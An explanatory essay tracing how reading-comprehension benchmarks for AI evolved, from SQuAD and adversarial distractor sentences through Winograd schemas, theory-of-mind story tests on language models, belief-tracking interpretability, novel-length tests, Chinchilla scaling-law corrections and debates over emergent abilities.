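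A year later Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning, of Stanford, published *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. Their own network scored 73.6% on CNN. More usefully, they sat down and read 100 of the questions:

| What the question required | Share of 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Finding a sentence with nearly the same words | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
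| Using a partial clue, such as an overlapping phrase | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Impossible because the labelling software had made a mistake | 8 |
| Ambiguous or too hard even for people | 17 |

The first three rows add up to 73, almost exactly the network's score. The network got nearly all of those questions right and failed most of the rest, so there was hardly any room left for improvement. Only two of the 100 questions tested the harder skill of combining information from different parts of an article, which is most of what people mean by following a story. Recognising a paraphrase is still a skill, however, and Deep Read did not have it.

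### January 2018

In 2016, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. They paid people to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer had to be a stretch of words in the paragraph.

This made the task convenient for neural networks. A typical system compares every word in the question with every word in the paragraph and then works out two probabilities for each word in the paragraph, that the answer starts there and that it ends there. If these are *s* and *e*, the system picks the start *i* and the end *j*, with *j* no earlier than *i*, that give the largest value of

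*s*(*i*) × *e*(*j*)

It never has to compose an answer, and because every paragraph contains one, it never has to decide whether the question can be answered.

In January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44 and 82.65, just above the human figure of 82.304. Slashdot's *AI Beats Humans at Reading Comprehension* (2018) repeated a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's system had given exact answers to more than 100,000 questions, which some were calling a landmark. The whole collection contained that many questions, and the systems had used most of them for training. The scores came from about 9,500 hidden questions, so Alibaba's system beat the human figure by about 13 answers.

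The human figure also needs some explanation. It came from taking one paid worker's answer to each question and checking whether it matched another worker's exactly. A reader on Slashdot quoted a paragraph about computer networks, in which packets of data on a shared medium may be delivered "according to a multiple access scheme". The question asks how they are delivered. Someone who answers "multiple access scheme" has understood perfectly well but scores zero if the other workers all included "according to". SQuAD has a second measure, called F1, that gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the words given that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that were given:

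F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SQuAD ignores "a" and "the", so the short answer has three words, all correct, out of a possible five. Precision is 1, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.75. On F1, the fairer measure, people scored 91.2 and the two machines between 88 and 89. The machines had passed people only on exact match, which gives no credit to an answer that stops at a different word from the reference answer.

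The same reader pointed out that nobody needs to understand networks to answer that question, because it repeats the words next to the answer. He suggested asking instead when packets are *not* forwarded in the order they arrive. Answering that would require noticing that the paragraph describes a normal case and some exceptions.

### The quarterback who wasn't there

By then researchers had shown how much SQuAD systems relied on matching words. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph and changed nothing else.

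One paragraph is about the American footballer Peyton Manning, the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. It mentions that the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the system under test correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang built their extra sentence as follows:

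1. They changed the details in the question to similar ones, so that Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV and 38 became 37.
2. They made up an answer of the right type, in this case the name Jeff Dean.
3. They combined these into a statement, and paid people to correct the English.

The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence is about a different man, number and game, and it doesn't mention anyone's age, but the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

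Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang added ungrammatical strings of words, the average for the four systems they tested fell to 7%. People's scores also dropped, from about 93% to 80%, partly because the procedure tried several sentences for each question and counted the worst result. But that drop was only a third the size of the systems' 39-point drop, and people had not been reading for matching words in the first place. The systems had learned to look for the part of the paragraph most like the question, and their training had not taught them that a near match isn't enough.

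Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton hid part of the test instead. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), they trained systems that saw only the question or only the passage. If such a system does well, the test can't require much reading. They began with bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks from Facebook with items like "Mary moved to the bathroom. John went to the hallway. Where is Mary?" On 14 of the 20 tasks, systems that never saw the question got more than half the answers right. On the Children's Book Test, systems that saw only the last of the passage's 20 sentences did about as well as those that saw them all. SQuAD and CNN were much better tests, because systems couldn't pass either one without both the question and the passage. So SQuAD systems did use the paragraph, and Jia and Liang's result shows only that they used it in a shallow way.

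Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang responded in 2018 with a second version of SQuAD, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not. A strong system scored 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one. Nine months after the new version came out, a system passed the human score on it too.

### One network for many tests

In those nine months, researchers changed the way they trained their systems. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a network first trained to predict hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. After fairly short further training on SQuAD questions, it scored 93.2% on the F1 measure, above the human score of 91.2%. The same network also did well on other tests after training on other questions, so researchers didn't have to design a new system for each test.

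The RACE reading test consists of nearly 100,000 questions that teachers wrote for the English exams of Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. When it appeared in 2017, the best system answered 44% correctly, and paid online workers answered 73% correctly. By late 2019 ALBERT, one of BERT's successors, had reached 89%.

Programs made similar progress on science exams. The Allen Institute for AI had been working for years on Aristo, a program that took the multiple-choice parts of New York State's school science exams. A typical question asks whether a magnet, filter paper, a balance or a voltmeter would best separate iron filings from black pepper. In a 2016 competition with prize money, none of several hundred teams got above 60% at eighth-grade level. Peter Clark and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that Aristo scored more than 90% at that level and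 more than 83% at twelfth-grade level. Aristo combined eight methods, including looking up sentences and reasoning over hand-built tables, but most of the improvement came from networks like BERT, which the team trained on RACE and then on science questions.

Clark and colleagues cautioned that this was not a full solution. Aristo skipped every question that had a diagram or needed a written answer. The questions it did answer were also not the kind of science questions that Ernest Davis had said would impress him, which are easy for people and hard for computers. Examiners have no reason to ask 13-year-olds, for example, whether you can carry iron filings in a fishing net.

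Systems could still use shortcuts. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao (2019) studied a test in which the reader must pick the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. BERT got 77%, only three points below untrained people, which they found suspicious. They discovered that words such as "not" were more common in the right answers. When they added a reversed copy of each argument, so that these words no longer hinted at the answer, BERT's score fell to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Saku Sugawara and colleagues (2020) tested a strong system of the same type as BERT on passages with the words shuffled within each sentence. Averaged over ten tests, including RACE and the second SQuAD, it kept 78.5% of its original score. Many of the questions could evidently be answered from the topic and a few telling words.

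### Pronouns again

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would be hard to pass by such means. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Because the sentences are almost identical, counting words or choosing the nearest noun should get at most one of them right. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair about councillors, demonstrators and violence in the early 1970s. The trophy sentences require knowledge similar to that needed for Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen", which also depends on knowing what fits inside what.

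For several years the schemas remained hard for programs. At a competition in 2016 the best program got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems, well short of the 90% it needed to reach the next round. Three years later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, also at the Allen Institute, got 90% on Levesque's original schemas with RoBERTa, another successor of BERT. They had first trained it on WinoGrande, their own collection of about 44,000 similar problems. They suspected that a program could guess the answers to some schemas because certain words appear together more often, so they used software to remove such problems from WinoGrande. On the remaining problems RoBERTa got 79% and people got 94%.

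SuperGLUE, which New York University and several partners released in 2019, put Winograd schemas together with seven other tasks, including questions about passages and choosing the likelier cause of an event. It replaced an earlier set called GLUE, which machines had used up in little more than a year. The tests from this period lasted as follows:

| Test | Released | Human score | Machines passed it | Months |
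|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | June 2016 | 82.3 | January 2018 | 19 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 |
| SQuAD, second version (exact match) | June 2018 | 86.8 | March 2019 | 9 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 |

### What each side made of it

Sceptics concluded that the tests had been at fault. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Gary Marcus, accepted that machines had beaten the schemas. They said that commonsense reasoning was still unsolved, which meant that the schemas had never been a good test of it.

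People on the other side see this as moving the goalposts. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how it happens. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and because people can see how the program works, they decide the test didn't require intelligence after all. The post is fairly sympathetic to the people moving the goalposts. Researchers use chess or a bar exam as a stand-in for something harder to measure, and the stand-in keeps turning out to be easier for machines than the real thing, because it comes with everything needed to answer it. The same is true of a reading test. The post considers about ten possible replacements and finds that only two meet all its criteria. One is doing the laundry in a stranger's house, and the other is acing the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition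 for undergraduates, which AI has since gone well past.

Rejecting a test after machines do well on it is fair if someone can identify the shortcut they used. Jia and Liang showed experimentally that SQuAD systems matched words, and Niven and Kao's experiments also exposed a shortcut in the argument test they studied. The case is weaker for the Winograd schemas, because RoBERTa still scored 79% without the giveaway problems, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

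People who think the gap is one of degree can point to how fast machines improved and how little of the improvement anyone designed. Charniak needed a special demon for unwanted presents and a special frame for shopping carts, but nobody gave BERT or its successors a rule about suitcases or magnets. The same training method worked for exams, pronouns and encyclopedia articles, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson. That range also bears on the complaint about narrow success, since SAM's scripts were no help with an editorial and JULIP could read only one text.

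BERT's results in late 2018 are therefore stronger evidence than the scores from that January. A system could earn most of the January marks by finding the sentence most like the question, so even a method that was about to stall would probably have scored as well. The January systems, which were designed around SQuAD, did stall, and BERT had overtaken them by the end of the year. BERT was less likely to have succeeded by luck or a single trick, because it did well on many tests with different weaknesses, although Sugawara's results with scrambled sentences suggest that the tests shared some of them.

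## What language models understand of the stories they read

BERT and its successors needed thousands of practice questions for each reading test they passed. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed only a few examples in the prompt, and people began to ask whether it understood what it read. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the institute that built the exam-taking program Aristo, thought it did not. In Stanford HAI's interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), he asked whether GPT-3 could understand a single sentence as richly as even a ten-year-old does, and answered "resoundingly no".

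### Etzioni's ten-year-old

Etzioni's main reason was that the method seemed too simple. He did not think predicting words, even over a huge amount of text, counted as reading. He also said nobody would want to rely on GPT-3 when taking the SAT, the American university entrance exam, because it made huge errors. He left open whether machines might become intelligent by another route, as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

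The scores of the time supported him. Given a few examples, GPT-3 got 47% on the high-school questions in RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese pupils, where guessing gets 25%. His remark about the SAT remained true for about two and a half years. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing section, higher than about 93% of test takers. GPT-4 did far worse on the Advanced Placement English literature exam, which requires essays about poems and fiction, scoring two out of five.

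We can compare language models with ten-year-olds fairly directly. In 2023 Max van Duijn and colleagues gave 11 language models a set of story tests that they had also given to children aged seven to ten, and most of the models did worse than the children. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports how newer models did on tests from the same set. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cupboard and explodes everywhere. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini both considered whether the father was being sarcastic, but decided that he hadn't noticed the flour. GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, got this story right and made only one partial mistake in the whole set.

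So Etzioni's claim about the abilities of such programs no longer holds. His reason for it was that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. That is harder to test because it concerns how a model arrives at its answers.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

A few months before that interview, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument for the same conclusion. They imagine two people, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but after listening long enough it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

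The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which is convincing because B used to say things like that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what to say, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that a system that learns from text alone could not, in principle, learn that relation. If they are right, more text would not help, and the gap is one of kind.

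The octopus story has been a poor predictor of how language models behave. When Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, it replied with nonsense, but today's chatbots give usable advice. The octopus could learn only from two people's chat, while language models are trained on survival manuals and a great many stories about bears. One would expect this improvement under the scaling hypothesis.

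In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For example, knowing how "aunt" relates to "parent" and "sister" helps someone understand the word more than having an aunt to point at. An older objection, from the philosopher Stevan Harnad, is that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone, however carefully it relates the words to one another.

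The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller restricted it to models that learn from form alone, and accepted that extra signals could help, such as code paired with tests of what it should do. Current models also learn from images and through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Someone who thinks understanding requires a link to the world can still question whether these links are good enough, but can no longer rule them out in principle.

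No test score can refute a definition, but the argument suggests looking for failures in stories where the answer depends on a physical scene that the text only hints at.

### A bag of popcorn labelled chocolate

The most popular test of whether a reader can follow a character's thoughts comes from child psychology. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Children start getting this right at about four, when they realise that Sally can believe something false. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others think and want.

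Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did as well as nine-year-olds on such stories. In the final version of his study, which used stricter scoring, GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Kosinski argued that either these models have theory of mind or psychologists need to rethink the tests they give to children.

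Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options, arguing that a test can work for children but not for machines, because a machine may get the same answers by a different procedure. He made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had got right. In one original, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. The changes should have altered the answers, but GPT-3.5 mostly gave the same ones as before.

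de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, in case models had seen Ullman's in training, and asked two questions about each. The table shows both sets of results:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer (2023) | GPT-5, points out of 2 | Claude with reasoning on, points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 2 | 2 |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 1 | 2 |
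| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 2 | 2 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 1.5 | 2 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 2 | 2 |

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table and never learned to multiply. He first reported that GPT-3.5 failed a second question about the transparent bag, but later corrected this because a double space he had typed by accident had caused the failure. The correction counted in the model's favour, but a reader who follows a story shouldn't give a different answer because of an extra space.

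By 2025 most of these failures had disappeared. Reasoning before answering helped. Claude got ten of the 14 points with reasoning on and seven with it off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps models use their existing abilities more reliably but doesn't add a new one.

### Why the glass box is hard

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out what GPT-4 was missing in one of these cases. Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. GPT-4 is asked whether she loves ice cream or jam. It answered such questions correctly only 20% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so its answers tended to follow the label.

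They then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised GPT-4's score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. When they wrote instead that she recognised what the label said, GPT-4 scored only 27%, so the extra sentence alone didn't explain the improvement. GPT-4 seems to have lacked the ordinary knowledge that people usually recognise what they see. The successful hint arguably almost gives away the answer, but GPT-4 still had to connect what Anna recognised with what delighted her, and it usually did.

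Newer models can solve the transparent bag story but still struggle when someone moves an object in plain view. In one of the new stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower on the suitcase when he gets home. Claude went through the events in order, called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

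de Haan and colleagues think the model fails because it can't picture the room. Claude's own remark suggests another explanation, that it recognised a famous type of puzzle and gave the usual answer. There is some evidence for this in scores they take from an earlier study, which used reworded versions of Sally's story. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, got 100% when the character had a false belief but only 36% when the character had a true one. GPT-4o had the opposite problem, with 38.5% and 80.5%. Much of o1-preview's apparent progress on false beliefs therefore came from expecting characters to be wrong.

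Some of the failures may also be due to the stories. Adu could easily walk towards the chest before he noticed the suitcase, and de Haan and colleagues didn't check what people would answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that adults sometimes fail on altered stories too.

When researchers have tested people and models on the same tasks, the best models have often done better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that make others believe something. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 48% of the time, which was not significantly different from people, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded.

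GPT-5 also avoids a common human mistake. Adults who know where an object really is tend to let that knowledge influence their guess about where someone else will look. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost 100% probability on a character looking where they had left the object, however long it reasoned.

Older models did worse on broader tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched or beat adults on stories about sarcasm and white lies, but scored about ten points below them on ToMBench, a test with eight kinds of task, where people scored 85.4%. A model can also answer individual questions correctly without a consistent view of the story. FANToM, a test that uses conversations some characters partly miss, gives credit only when a model answers a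 whole set of questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 11% and o1-preview 44% on its strictest measure.

### Inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for a record of who knows what. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* with Llama-3-70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. In their stories, two people working in a restaurant each fill a container. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, then Carla might fill a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes is in the cup.

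Llama processes text in 80 successive layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word. Prakash and colleagues found that it works out the answer like this:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the numbers for each person and container include a marker of the order in which they appeared. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the numbers for each drink include copies of these markers. "Coffee" now carries a record that it belongs with the second person and the second container, and that it is the second drink.
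3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model takes their markers to the end of the prompt, looks back for a drink with matching markers, and retrieves "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it looks back again to find out which word the second drink was, and fetches "coffee".

To test this, they wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then ran the model on the original story, but replaced the numbers at the end of the prompt with those from the second story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer".

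"Beer" is the wrong answer to the original question, and the second story doesn't mention beer. The result makes sense if the transplanted numbers stood for "the first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. Prakash and colleagues saw this consistently across 80 pairs of stories. They also found that a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" leads the model to create another marker, which it uses to add what Carla did to what Bob knows.

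This is strong evidence against the idea that the model just picks a word that often appears near "Carla" and "cup". It has a general procedure that works for new combinations of names and drinks. But the stories were very simple, and the experiments used only those the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not how often. Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still say the model doesn't know what coffee is.

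Sahin and colleagues asked whether this sort of procedure is specific to reasoning about minds. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and a Google model. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model must say where the truck is in the photograph. A third version uses computer code. The program either makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name.

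Largely the same heads detected all three kinds of out-of-date record. For Qwen, the correlation between their effects in the belief stories and in the code was 0.87. Sahin and colleagues also took the pattern of activity that marks a photograph as out of date and added it while the model read about Alice. This changed the model's answer about Alice at least as strongly as adding the pattern from belief stories did. People seem to do this differently, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs.

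A general detector of out-of-date records could explain why plain-view stories are hard. Adu missed the move, so his belief is out of date until he looks around the room. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested stories in which a character learns something new after missing a change. They also warn that their stories are very regular and that models may fail on more varied ones. Melanie Sclar and colleagues had a program generate new stories and search for difficult ones, and GPT-4o answered only 9% of those correctly. Because the program selected difficult stories, this score is a poor guide to average performance, but a dependable reader shouldn't have such large gaps.

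### Whole novels

A reader who can follow Adu's flower for six sentences may still lose track over 300 pages. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them or on discussions of them. People who had read the books for pleasure wrote 1,001 pairs of statements, each pair containing one true and one false statement about the same event. The model received the entire book and judged one statement at a time. It got credit for a pair only if it judged both statements correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

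The NoCha test's website gives an example from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true statement is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false one is that she can. To choose correctly, the reader has to know that the key is actually the cure for a poison.

People judged 148 of 152 statements correctly, or 97.4%. If those statements made up 76 complete pairs, people got between 95% and 97% of the pairs right. The best model in mid-2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. No model with downloadable parameters did better than guessing. Models averaged 59.8% when a sentence or two of the book was enough to judge the statements, and 41.6% when they needed the whole book. Finding a sentence is evidently much easier for models than following a plot, since GPT-4 Turbo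 got only 40% overall but had a perfect score on a popular test that hides one sentence in a text of similar length.

A year later, models did much better on a similar test. Fiction.liveBench asks 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. According to Epoch AI, readers must track the order of events, what the characters think, and things the story only implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reported that o3, from April 2025, scored 100% on texts of about 96,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. It also reported that o3 became less accurate on even longer texts and Gemini held up better. With so few questions, a single answer changes the score by about three percentage points, and developers may have trained the models on the original stories, which were online. So o3's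 perfect score doesn't prove that it would do as well as people on NoCha.

More recent results suggest that finding the right part of a long book is now harder for models than understanding it. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested models on 176 questions about long fiction. Given the chapter that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got all of them right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 175. Given only the passages picked out by a standard search program, each got 18%. The perfect score for Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence because the same model had checked the questions beforehand, but that doesn't explain Gemini's score.

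### Davis's criterion for text and film

Ernest Davis told AI Impacts that one feat that would impress him was answering questions about basic narrative text. On any ordinary reading, models met this criterion by 2025. They can explain sarcasm and white lies and say what one character thinks another believes, and the best models can answer questions about a novel-length story.

A strict judge could still object that models fail on stories as basic as Adu's, about a flower on a suitcase. On plain-view stories about objects "on" things, the models of 2025 did no better than GPT-3.5 did in 2023, although over the same period models mostly stopped making errors on stories with misleading labels and became far better at keeping track of a long plot. Bender and Koller's argument would lead one to expect this kind of plain-view failure. But GPT-5 got half marks on the stories with transparent containers,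 where the other models got none, so even this weakness may be shrinking. Three or four models and a handful of stories are too few to show that fixing it requires a new method.

Sceptics can also repeat their complaint that a reading test supplies everything needed to answer it, which is still true of tests on whole novels. In 2023 *Second Thoughts* compared a model that passes one such test after another to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments, which is a great achievement but no reason to expect the player to win the Tour de France.

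Davis's criterion also covered films, for which there is much less evidence. CinePile, a test from 2024, asks about film clips averaging less than three minutes. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 60% on it, compared with 73% for people. Today's models are much stronger, but short clips don't show whether they can follow a plot for two hours. *CoMMET* (2026) notes that most tests of how well models understand characters' minds use text alone, and that several of those with pictures or video mostly show scenes in people's homes. A fair test of Davis's criterion would need to use full-length films and ask about things that nobody on screen says aloud, because a model can answer many questions from the subtitles.

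## Whether abilities grow gradually or appear suddenly with scale

In 2023 GPT-3.5 got nearly all of Ullman's altered stories wrong, and two years later newer models got most of them right. If abilities grow gradually with scale, researchers can anticipate a missing one and estimate how much larger models must get to have it, but if abilities appear suddenly, one model can fail completely at a task that the next does well. The scaling laws that lead Kaplan to call AI progress predictable forecast how well a model guesses text, and predicting which tasks it can do requires a further inference.

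### A formula for prediction error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the final loss, meaning the average penalty per token:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A, B, E, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results.

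The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, then refitted the formula. Part of the error came from rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. The rest came from the fitting program stopping too early, which the original team confirmed.

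| | E | A | *a* | B | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is:

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

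With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it is:

1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862

The published constants give 1.94 and 1.81, so the correction cuts the predicted gain from 0.12 to 0.09.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this gain requires 100 times as much compute. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, that will take a little over three years. The gain removes more than half of the avoidable loss but reduces total loss by only 4%. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%.

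The correction did not change the main practical lesson from Hoffmann and colleagues, that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Developers had been making models larger while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the best ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, hardly changes with scale. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now deliberately go far beyond this ratio because a small model with extra training is cheap to run.

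### What the irreducible term means

Researchers call E the irreducible loss because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, however well the reader understands it. After "He barks when he feels the", the next word could be "rain", "wind" or "cold", so a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. With the corrected constants, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of about 16%.

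E comes from extending the curve for machines to infinite size and infinite text, not from testing people, so it doesn't measure human performance. It describes a perfect predictor of text, which no person could outperform. Its value depends on the text and on how the developers split it into tokens. It is also uncertain, since fitting the same formula more carefully moved E by 0.12, more than the gain from 100 times the compute.

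E also doesn't limit what a model can do. The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the time a model spends thinking about a question. Because loss is an average, a model's loss could be very close to E while the model still makes the rare mistakes that, Gwern argues, only understanding would remove.

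*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original results well, but its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute from the original models widens.

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and was trained on much less text. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.00, only 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

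### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Abilities don't always improve as smoothly with scale as the loss does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples, including three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with six billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

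The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, much as Bar-Hillel asked about "pen". GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which also read from left to right, did better than guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters. More scale was therefore enough to start closing a gap that GPT-3's developers had suspected was one of kind.

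Some techniques help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved results on mathematics problems only in models with more than roughly 100 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warned against treating such thresholds as fixed, since a smaller model might gain the same ability from better data. That has happened on the MMLU benchmark, where a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

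### Twenty steps in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*²⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
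|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the last column barely changes between 0.70 and 0.80, then rises steeply. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero, and researchers would conclude that it lacked the ability. LeCun used the same formula to argue that mistakes pile up in long answers, but it also implies, more hopefully, that a small improvement in each step greatly improves the whole answer.

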